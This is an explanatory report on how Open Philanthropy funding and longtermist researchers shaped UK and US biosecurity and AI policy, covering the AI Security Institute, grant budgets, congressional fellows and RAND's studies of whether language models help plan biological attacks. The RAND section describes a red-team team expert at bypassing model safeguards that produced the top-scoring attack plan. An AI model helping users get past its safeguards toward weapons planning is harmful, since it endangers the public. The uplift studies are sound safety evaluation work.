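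The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its best-documented link with the Oxford group is Jade Leung, who had written with Nelson, Lewis and Millett about tracing engineered organisms. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recruited her from OpenAI, where she led work on governance, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced her promotion to chief technology officer. Leung's field was AI governance, but she already knew the work of Oxford's biosecurity researchers.

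Many other staff came from elsewhere. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including weapons inspectors and public health researchers. The newspaper gives no breakdown, so the share of biosecurity staff with longtermist ties is unknown. Even if a high share of the think-tank specialists who advised the government had such ties, that would not prove the same of the institute's staff.

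The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team studies both language models and more specialised models in biology and chemistry, according to the institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist*. This matches the division in Sandbrink's paper and in the centre's advice to ministers. Other specialists were drawing the same distinction by then, so the match does not prove that the paper or the advice led the team to adopt it.

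The team has also produced the kind of evidence that Sandbrink asked for in December 2023. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute's researchers checked the plans in a real laboratory. Their result gives better support, at least for planning, to a claim that Sandbrink had softened for lack of a comparison group.

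### What Britain gained, and what it risked

When the taskforce began work, Sandbrink, Nelson and their colleagues had already thought about who might misuse biology, which steps would stop them and how much information was safe to publish, which saved Britain time. A ministry that had to recruit virologists and teach them about language models, or machine-learning engineers and teach them about pathogens, would have started more slowly. Moulange could read a technical paper on a protein model and explain to officials what it meant for export controls or DNA screening.

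The specialists also brought proposals that did not depend on any particular forecast about AI. Moulange told Wiblin that a cost-benefit analysis by the centre favoured compulsory screening of DNA orders even if Britain acted alone. Screening would also catch an attacker who had not used a chatbot, so ministers could support it without deciding how dangerous AI was.

Officials risked mistaking agreement within one network for independent confirmation. Open Philanthropy funded Sandbrink's doctorate and became a major funder of the centre that employed Nelson and Moulange. They also advised on one another's subjects. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thanks all three, along with Lewis from the Oxford team. If the three shared a mistaken assumption about what stops terrorists, a minister who consulted them all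 might hear it from each.

The network was not closed, however. The same acknowledgements name more than thirty people, including Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied past weapons programmes and stresses how hard it was for them to acquire and organise expertise. People inside the network also criticise it. Moulange believes that researchers have concentrated too much on whether AI helps complete beginners, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. He thinks AI does more for people with some expertise, such as scientists with doctorates, who know enough to use the help but still have gaps to fill. He told Wiblin that most studies of beginners had found little benefit. The institute's result on planning is a notable exception, so specialists with similar backgrounds can still disagree about whom governments should worry about.

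Doubts from outside the network may be heard less patiently. Moulange complained that he still met biosecurity experts who called tacit knowledge an insurmountable barrier and had never heard of a recent test in which AI models outscored virologists on laboratory troubleshooting. This was a fair complaint, because an adviser who doesn't know the main evidence is a poor guide. But he also accepted that a written test cannot measure physical skill at the bench. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* cites an American national academies report that design tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical organism. A department that heard only from people who followed AI closely could underestimate that difficulty.

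The centre also has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it develops policy, advises government on it and helps place experts in government posts. Think tanks often do all three, and Moulange's secondment is a normal way for a ministry to borrow scarce knowledge. Still, an official who once worked at the centre may be more easily persuaded by its proposals.

Secrecy makes these risks harder to check. Until its first public trends report, the AI Security Institute had shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies. There are good reasons to withhold details that might help an attacker, as Lewis, Millett and their colleagues argued in 2018. But when only a small group can see the evidence, it is more important for its members not to have all learned the subject from one another. Moulange seems to recognise the gap, since the advice accompanying his interview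 said that people with deep experience in national security or intelligence were especially needed, and invited them to contact the centre.

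## The biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy helped pay for Piers Millett's post at Oxford and for Jonas Sandbrink's doctorate. It later became a major funder of the think tank that employed Cassidy Nelson and Richard Moulange. Its staff therefore influenced who could afford to work on engineered pandemics, and where. It also ran a large AI safety grant programme, so few organisations were better placed to move specialists from one field to the other.

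Open Philanthropy began as a collaboration between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

### An outside expert for a new programme

Biosecurity attracted the funder partly because other philanthropists had neglected it. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, an early review, noted that the US government had spent nearly $6 billion on the subject in 2012, while private donors gave very little. By 2015, finding a full-time biosecurity specialist was the top priority in GiveWell's plans for global catastrophic risks. AI was in the next priority group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

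Despite that order, staff thought AI might be the greater danger. They considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on their list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". But biosecurity involved governments, hospitals, laboratories and treaties, and they doubted a generalist could find the best grants in such a complicated field. AI risk was still a small field, and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to it.

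Until the specialist arrived, the same people covered both AI risk and biosecurity. Howie Lempel attended a conference on AI risk for Open Philanthropy and appears in the write-up of an early grant for a meeting of biosecurity experts. In that write-up, Open Philanthropy admitted that its staff did not know enough to set priorities in biosecurity. It hoped to learn from how a large and varied group of experts would set theirs.

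In the job advertisement *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, Open Philanthropy asked for "a recognized expert", ideally with ten years' experience, five of them in a leadership role. The new officer would start with $10–15 million a year to give away and needed working relationships with policymakers, civil servants and researchers. Open Philanthropy did not ask for any tie to effective altruism, but it wanted someone comfortable with expected value, the practice of weighing each possible outcome by its probability, which effective altruists use heavily.

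Jaime Yassif, later the first author of *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, got the job. According to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*, she had a doctorate in biophysics and came from the US Department of Defense. There she had helped oversee the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. She had also worked in the health department on an international effort to improve countries' defences against outbreaks.

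Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in grants, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. The grants started biosecurity programmes at several think tanks, trained future leaders, supported new work in China and India, and encouraged discussion of global catastrophic biological risks. NTI's claim that they "rebuilt the field" is an employer's praise, but $40 million was a lot of money in a field with so few private donors.

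Yassif then returned to NTI, which announced her appointment together with a three-year, $1.9 million Open Philanthropy grant for the projects she would run. She later became vice-president for biological policy (NTI, *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*) and stepped down at the end of 2025. By then she had published several pieces on AI and biology.

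Yassif was a community insider by the time she wrote about AI, because she had run a longtermist funder's biosecurity programme. But she had learned her subject in government and at older security organisations, and the funder hired her for that knowledge. As with Millett, one job can make an established expert look like a product of the community. Yassif was already working on biosecurity when AI became relevant to it.

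### How grants change careers

A funder can make it affordable for scientists to change subject, though it cannot order them to. It does this on the largest scale through grants to institutes. The funder chooses the institute and usually the subject, and the institute then chooses whom to employ. RAND, SecureBio and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have received such grants. Smaller awards go to people whose careers are not yet settled.

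Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals* records one set of early awards. Open Philanthropy also published a notice about a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, and the remaining examples come from its list of grants.

| What the grant paid for | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Work and study in biosecurity | Individuals, December 2021 | $540,285 |
| A biosecurity fellowship, with the money spread over two years | Federation of American Scientists | $480,000 |
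| Fellowships, policy work and running costs | Council on Strategic Risks | $6,530,000 |
| A policy fellowship | University of Maryland, September 2023 | $286,000 |
| A biosecurity networking event | Effective Altruism UK | $7,500 |

A hypothetical chemist finishes a doctorate with no plan to study disease. A funder's study award pays for a year of epidemiology, and a fellowship from the same funder then introduces the chemist to officials who work on biological weapons. Two years later, a new institute that depends on a large grant from the funder advertises a suitable job. The chemist chooses each step freely, but might not have had any of these options without the funder. If the institute also works on AI, the chemist can move into that work after just a conversation with a colleague.

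The smallest grant in the table, for $7,500, is the most direct link between biosecurity and effective altruism. It allowed an effective altruist organisation to introduce its members to people already working on pandemics. The fellowships at the Council on Strategic Risks and the Federation of American Scientists went through older institutions, whose fellows may have had no interest in effective altruism. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy is therefore weaker evidence of allegiance to the movement than a post at the Future of Humanity Institute.

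The funder's hiring also influences later grants, because new grantmakers help choose who receives them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, investigated the grant to the Federation of American Scientists.

### The present team

Snyder-Beattie worked at a personalised-medicine start-up before joining the Future of Humanity Institute. He spent five years there as a programme manager and then director of research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. He holds an Oxford doctorate in zoology and went through the Johns Hopkins Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, so part of his training came from the older health-security establishment.

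After Andrew Snyder-Beattie stepped down as research director, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £20,000 towards the costs of his research and his research group, according to Good Ventures. He now runs the funder's biosecurity programme and has directed more than $200 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. Before he began directing its grants, the funder had supported both the institute where he worked and his own research.

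Yassif came to the funder from government. Snyder-Beattie's ties to longtermism were much closer than hers when he took the post. He came from the Oxford institute where Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom worked, and he and Millett had already made the longtermist case for spending on biosecurity.

Damon Binder took a less predictable route, earning a doctorate in physics at Princeton and then studying existential risks as a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. He joined the funder's biosecurity team in September 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Damon Binder*. He is also a mentor at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. In MATS's *Damon Binder*, he says he investigates biological risks and also thinks about "whether AI could enable other dangerous technologies".

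Binder came to biology through a general interest in existential risk, which also included AI, so it would be hard to present him as a biologist who discovered AI. The two subjects may never have been separate careers for him.

The team has grown to 11 people, listed in Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Short profiles describe most of Snyder-Beattie's colleagues, including *James Wagstaff*, *Chris Bakerlee*, *Christian Ruhl*, *Constantin Arnscheidt*, *Conor McGurk* and *Adin Richards*. MATS profiles another in *Aman Patel*.

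| Team member | Subject studied | Work before or between periods at the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Zoology | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Damon Binder | Physics | Future of Humanity Institute |
| James Wagstaff | Structural biology | Drug discovery, an Oxford research fellowship, a fund on "mirror life" |
| Chris Bakerlee | Evolutionary genetics | McKinsey, a management consultancy |
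| Christian Ruhl | History and philosophy of science, international relations | Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks |
| Constantin Arnscheidt | Physics, earth science | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge |
| Conor McGurk | Computer science, philosophy | Safe AI Forum, an AI safety non-profit |
| Adin Richards | Geology-biology, public health | Institute for Progress, as a biotechnology fellow |
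| Aman Patel | Computational neuroscience | Blueprint Biosecurity, a pandemic-prevention non-profit |

Five of these nine people studied some branch of the life sciences. Snyder-Beattie, Binder, Ruhl, Arnscheidt and McGurk had worked on existential or global catastrophic risk, or on AI safety, for another organisation. Only Snyder-Beattie belongs to both groups, so the team's biologists and the people who came from longtermist institutes were mostly different people. Patel came from a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded.

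The funder had changed what it looked for in recruits. In a notice from 2025 or earlier, *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, the team said that most of its open roles did not require a background in biology. A decade before, the funder had wanted a recognised expert with many contacts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier advertisement was for someone to found a programme and the later one was for junior staff. Even so, the founding officer had to bring expertise the organisation lacked, whereas recruits to an established team could learn much of the subject from colleagues.

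Bakerlee's background makes the team harder to generalise about. He has a Harvard doctorate in genetics, and completed the Johns Hopkins programme and a Council on Strategic Risks fellowship on ending biological weapons programmes. His profile shows no earlier job at a longtermist institution. If he begins to publish on AI, his post will make him an insider by definition, even though he trained mostly at universities and security organisations.

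### One leader, two budgets

Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, leads its work on both AI and biosecurity. She therefore oversees the budgets that pay many longtermist biosecurity specialists and many AI safety researchers. She is an economist who worked at the AI company DeepMind before joining the funder in 2021, and she first led its work on global health and farm animal welfare, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Emily Oehlsen*.

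Both budgets have grown very quickly. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from the second half of 2026.

| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | More than $150 million so far | On course for more than $1 billion |

AI safety received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. The 2026 figures are not comparable, because one covers only part of the year and the other is a full-year forecast. The AI column covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", so it may leave out some grants for AI policy.

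The biosecurity and AI budgets both slightly more than doubled in 2025, so it is unlikely that the funder raised its AI spending at the expense of biosecurity. But the gap between them widened from $138 million in 2024 to $286 million in 2025. One AI safety grant in 2026, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, was about as large as the biosecurity total reported for the year. Somebody who could work in either field would find far more new jobs in AI.

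The biosecurity team's web page lists an older total of more than $260 million granted since the work began. Subtracting the three years in the table leaves only about $15 million for everything before 2024, although Yassif alone managed about $40 million. The page's total probably leaves out many of the 2026 grants or counts them differently.

The funder has also reduced the number of people who must agree to a grant, so a typical one now needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator. It made this change for speed, which helps researchers who have good ideas but no salary. The change also means that two people can decide whether a new institute exists, and therefore which specialists it hires.

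The team's grantmaking has increasingly connected biosecurity with AI, and a specialist could answer its 2026 call with a proposal on AI without leaving biosecurity. The call invited proposals from anyone working against catastrophic biological threats. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gave as examples viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The forum announcement, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, added that AI could make it easier for attackers to pursue new biological weapons.

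### Calls to leave AI for biosecurity

In a short undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya Cotra bet that a number of effective altruists should leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She was addressing generalists, meaning people good at operations, analysis, writing and generally getting things done. She called Snyder-Beattie a colleague, so she was presumably still at the funder. The funder's staff would have had little reason to ask for this move if longtermists had simply been moving biosecurity people into AI.

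Cotra put existential risk at roughly 20–30 per cent from AI and 1–3 per cent from biology, but her case rested on how much one more person could achieve. At the middle of each range, 25 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for biology, a person who removed one-thousandth of the AI risk would lower the total by 0.025 percentage points. To do as much good in biosecurity, the same person would have to remove one-eightieth of the biological risk, a share 12.5 times larger.

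Cotra thought a gap of that kind was plausible because biosecurity had fewer people and more obvious tasks, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air or surfaces. She wrote that generalists in AI often struggled to tell whether their work helped at all, whereas an engineer could test whether a mask worked. She recommended the switch especially to mechanical engineers, materials scientists and physicists, and said that a background in biology mattered less than readers might assume.

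One reader objected that comparing the two percentages left out other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing AI-enabled coups or making a good future better. Cotra agreed that these could justify staying in AI, but said most generalists there worked on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which she thought comparable with biology. Another reader saw little evidence that biology posed an existential risk at all and was given mirror life as an example, though one example of a possible catastrophe does not show how likely it is. This reader's doubt resembles the criticism of Ord's estimate.

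The numbers also show how connected the two fields' thinking had become. Cotra said that biosecurity was not her area and that she had largely taken the biological estimate from Snyder-Beattie. She guessed that it included people using language models or design tools to make worse weapons, but not a hostile AI using a pathogen to seize power. She also said that Snyder-Beattie's views on how soon superintelligence might arrive were broadly similar to hers. The head of the biosecurity programme was thus already taking AI into account, and an AI specialist was relying on him for biology. This is efficient if he is right, but it means that their biological estimates are not independent.

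The team made a similar appeal in a hiring notice written before the funder changed its name. It said AI risks might be larger but called biosecurity "severely lacking in talent". By the second half of 2026, Coefficient Giving was describing both fields as having more promising projects than people to carry them out. That gives less reason to switch from AI safety to biosecurity than the earlier appeals did, since anyone who switched would leave a gap in AI safety too.

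A few people have moved towards biosecurity. McGurk co-founded and managed the Safe AI Forum before becoming the biosecurity team's chief of staff in August 2025. Patel mentors trainees in physical biodefence at MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers that now also prepares people for work on pandemics. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* describes another training scheme and credits much of its reasoning to Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. The fellowship's founders argue that the most serious biological threats are mostly engineered and that AI may be making them worse.

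These cases show that people have not moved only from biosecurity to AI, but they are too few to show which direction is more common. Nobody has published a count of the people who followed Cotra's advice. Budgets are still much larger for AI. Most of the visible movement was among people who already belonged to the longtermist community or worked for organisations close to it.

The direction in which people move between the fields affects expertise as well as numbers. A virologist who joins an AI safety group brings knowledge that the group may lack, whereas a software engineer who leaves AI safety for pandemic work brings no new biology to either field. But the engineer may appear on an AI panel a few years later as a biosecurity specialist, so anyone judging the panel's outside knowledge would need to check its members' earlier careers as well as their job titles.

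### Paid fellows in Washington

The funder's influence on careers became a political issue in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Some fellows worked on AI or closely related issues for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three who were helping the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Others worked at the defence, state and homeland security departments. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

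Politico described the fellows as closely tied to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from rules on more immediate harms, and several called the arrangement a conflict of interest. It was legal because, as Lazzaro explains, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies.

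Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million and says Horizon's links to effective altruism "run deep". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder and Horizon were separate. He denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in a conservative magazine.

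Levine also said that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. The two organisations were therefore closer at the beginning than the word "separate" suggests. This history does not show that Open Philanthropy picked any of the fellows. Levine answers that charge better than the broader one, that Open Philanthropy shaped the group. A funder can shape a group of advisers without choosing its members, by deciding that their subject deserves a fellowship and that a particular organisation should run it.

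Some critics also suspected a commercial motive. The New American quotes Raji, who argued that licences for advanced AI would entrench a few large companies within Open Philanthropy's network. Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, a leading AI company. In 2025 he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner reported that the stake was worth about $500 million by then. The transfer addressed the concern about his personal profit, but it came two years after Politico's report.

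Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, more than 20 times Horizon's first grant. But unlike lobbyists, who have to ask for meetings, fellows may help draft bills. Congressional offices accept fellows partly because the offices have few technical staff of their own.

Lazzaro does not say how many of the fellows had trained in biology, so the episode does not show that biosecurity specialists in particular moved into AI policy through Horizon. The salary alone also does not make someone an insider, since some fellows may have had no earlier tie to the community.

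The fellowship does seem to keep people in government work. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, though, and applicants usually want a policy career already, so the fellowship can't be the only reason they stayed. But even for them, a paid first year in a senator's office is hard to get any other way.

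## Jason Matheny and RAND

Open Philanthropy also gave tens of millions of dollars to RAND, an American research organisation that was founded after the Second World War and has advised the US government for decades. RAND is less of an outsider to longtermism than its history suggests, because its president since July 2022, Jason Matheny, once belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute. He had worked on pandemics, human extinction and AI before joining RAND.

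### From public health to AI policy

Matheny trained as a health economist. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023) lists a master's degree in public health and a doctorate in applied economics, both from Johns Hopkins, along with degrees in art history and business. As a doctoral student he also worked at the Center for Biosecurity, where he studied the risks of biological weapons and pandemics, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*.

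In his best-known early paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Matheny argued that preventing an unlikely catastrophe could be worth a great deal because it would protect every future human life. As an illustration, if a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived, a programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, far more than most health spending could. Matheny's own worked example was asteroid impacts. Ten years later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie made much the same argument for biosecurity.

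Matheny returned to the subject in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (2008), written with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and Ćirković. The institute listed the article on its website. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on Congress's website includes Oxford University among his employers before he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American intelligence agencies. He later became IARPA's director.

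The first clear evidence of Matheny's work on AI comes from his time in government. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he co-led the national AI research plan that the White House released in 2016 and joined the White House's Select Committee on AI in 2018. Congress also appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that year, four years before ChatGPT's release, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland.

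Matheny then became the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Washington Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of its money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held senior White House posts in technology and national security. When he moved to RAND, *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (RAND, 2022) described a career spent anticipating dangers "from synthetic viruses to artificial intelligence".

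Matheny was a community insider before any of his recorded AI work, because he had already held a post at Oxford's longtermist institute. He had been writing about extinction in general since 2007, a subject that includes both engineered pandemics and advanced AI, so it would be odd to call him a biosecurity specialist who switched to AI. The 2007 paper is better evidence of longtermist reasoning than any of the later funding, because it is his own argument. The label "effective altruist" comes from journalists.

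### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy lists $14 million for biosecurity at RAND, recommended by Andrew Snyder-Beattie. It filed five other gifts under risks from advanced AI. The earliest, made in April 2023, started a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the largest and lists the later ones. Each gift was for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

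| Filed under | Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Not given | $14 million | Policy and technical research, and training people for biosecurity work |
| AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| AI | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies |
| AI | 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
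| AI | 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| AI | After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |

The AI gifts total $29.5 million, a little over twice the biosecurity gift. The gap between AI and biosecurity was much wider in the funder's overall budget, so its support for RAND leaned further towards biology than its giving as a whole. Actual spending on AI was also below $29.5 million, since part of the money went to the graduate school and to research on China.

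Gifts of this kind depend partly on confidence in a person, and Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. It already knew him as a grantee because it had provided most of CSET's funding. This is a closer relationship than a foundation usually has with the head of a large research organisation. The gift let Matheny fund work on subjects he cared about without first finding a government client.

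RAND as a whole does not depend on Open Philanthropy. It had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue a year after Matheny joined, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. The two AI gifts in 2023 came to $16 million, less than 5 per cent of that revenue. Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND before Matheny arrived, giving $103,000 in 2014 for a report on legalising marijuana, according to its *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*.

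But some parts of RAND depend more on philanthropy. VentureBeat reported in December 2023 that RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies, relied on philanthropic gifts, including Open Philanthropy's. Its director, Sella Nevo, called it RAND's youngest centre and one of its smallest. It studied DNA screening, ways to detect unknown pathogens, and AI in biology. A researcher there could lose their job if the gifts stopped, even though the loss would have little effect on RAND as a whole.

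### A trial that found no difference

RAND's best-known work on AI and biology is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a controlled study from January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked whether language models helped people plan an attack more than the internet did. None of the three had trained in biology. Mouton's doctorate is in aeronautical engineering, Lucas's in political science and Guest's in social statistics.

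They set up twelve main teams of three researchers, who played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Nobody did any laboratory work.

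Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored separately, met to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. This prevents a good score on one side from hiding a bad one on the other. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37 instead of the ordinary average of 2.88.

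| Information available | Main teams | Average combined score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | 0.12 higher | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | 0.56 lower | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | 0.22 lower | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, and these were all well above that. The judges did not rate any plan satisfactory.

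Twelve teams are too few to rule out a useful amount of help. The standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance, was about 0.45 points. That gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A real improvement of 0.8 points could easily have gone undetected, though it would have raised the average score of the internet-only plans by almost a quarter.

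Differences between the teams mattered more than access to a model. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to models. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. The third was expert at bypassing models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest. But only four experts judged that plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also found that this team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research.

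Model A refused so many questions that its users often went back to searching the web. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers. The result describes two products from summer 2023 with their safeguards in place, and it may understate the underlying models' knowledge. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discussed the study's limits and quoted RAND's broader conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Mouton and colleagues were more cautious in the study itself, writing that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful and recommending larger tests as the technology improved.

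### The case that newer models raise the risk

On the last day of 2025, RAND published a paper that reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey 2025) argued that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person through important parts of weapons development. Brent and McKelvey had posted a first version in June.

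Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Sandbrink had treated as a partial barrier. They thought safety assessments relied on this barrier too heavily. They cited a Norwegian extremist who had managed difficult chemistry, and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures, to argue that much of what makes technical work succeed can be put into words. If so, a language model can explain it. They then questioned three models about a demanding virology task and judged the models' guidance accurate.

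Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models are good evidence that the models could provide the information. They are weaker evidence of how much the models would help an attacker, because Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves and had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's earlier study had a comparison group, but it used older models and few teams. Both papers can be right, because the earlier one tested whether 2023 models improved people's plans and the later one examined what 2024 models could explain.

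Later evidence gives more support to Brent and McKelvey's view, at least on planning. The British AI Security Institute found a large benefit for non-experts, using the kind of comparison that Brent and McKelvey's paper lacked. At RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues, with Guest again a co-author, tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). The agents could choose specialised biological tools and begin to operate them, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. Sandbrink had worried about this combination of language models and biological tools in 2023. The study covered first steps with the tools, and Lee and colleagues called for separate tests of whether agents could design anything with them.

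### Money and independence

The 2024 result counts against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy pays for alarming findings. Mouton and colleagues thanked Matheny for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risks, and Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, for overseeing the group of projects that included the study. Both men took the dangers of AI seriously, and Alstott had recommended AI rules to Congress four months earlier, but RAND still published a finding that gave their critics a useful argument.

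The study's funding came from "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", and Mouton and colleagues did not name the donors. Open Philanthropy may or may not have funded the study directly, but it was giving Matheny money for related research at the time, so the researchers had some reason to care what it thought.

Suppose a sceptic thinks it equally likely that RAND's researchers were independent or that they leaned towards their funder's fears. If independent researchers would have reported no difference half the time, and biased ones a fifth of the time, one null result should raise her confidence in their independence from 50 to about 71 per cent. These numbers are invented, and she might choose others. The null result also hurt RAND less than it first seems to, because a finding about last year's models leaves plenty of reason to fund tests of next year's.

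Open Philanthropy gave RAND the $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center after the study appeared. This suggests that its researchers could report an unwelcome result without losing support, although the grantmakers may simply have wanted to know the answer.

Money probably influenced RAND's choice of question more than its answer. A president with different interests might have had the same researchers study hospital capacity or natural outbreaks instead. The 2024 study is evidence that RAND's staff answered a longtermist question honestly, but not that they would have chosen it without Matheny and his donors.

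The study also included people from outside the longtermist network. Of the 45 researchers who played attackers, 27 came from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity consultancy that helped design the exercise. Many were probably new to AI risk. RAND has also recruited people closer to that network, including the biologist Seth Donoughe, who came from SecureBio.

### The 2023 executive order

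President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the reporting requirements. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and described Matheny and Alstott as "well-known effective altruists", according to VentureBeat. The two men had worked together in the White House.

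RAND acknowledged helping, but its account of how much it wrote differed from Politico's. A 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised both accounts. Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, and a spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security.

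Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. That is consistent with RAND having a large influence, but the order came only six weeks later, and Alstott may have been recommending ideas officials already favoured. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift is more relevant, because it created a fund to inform policymakers about emerging technology.

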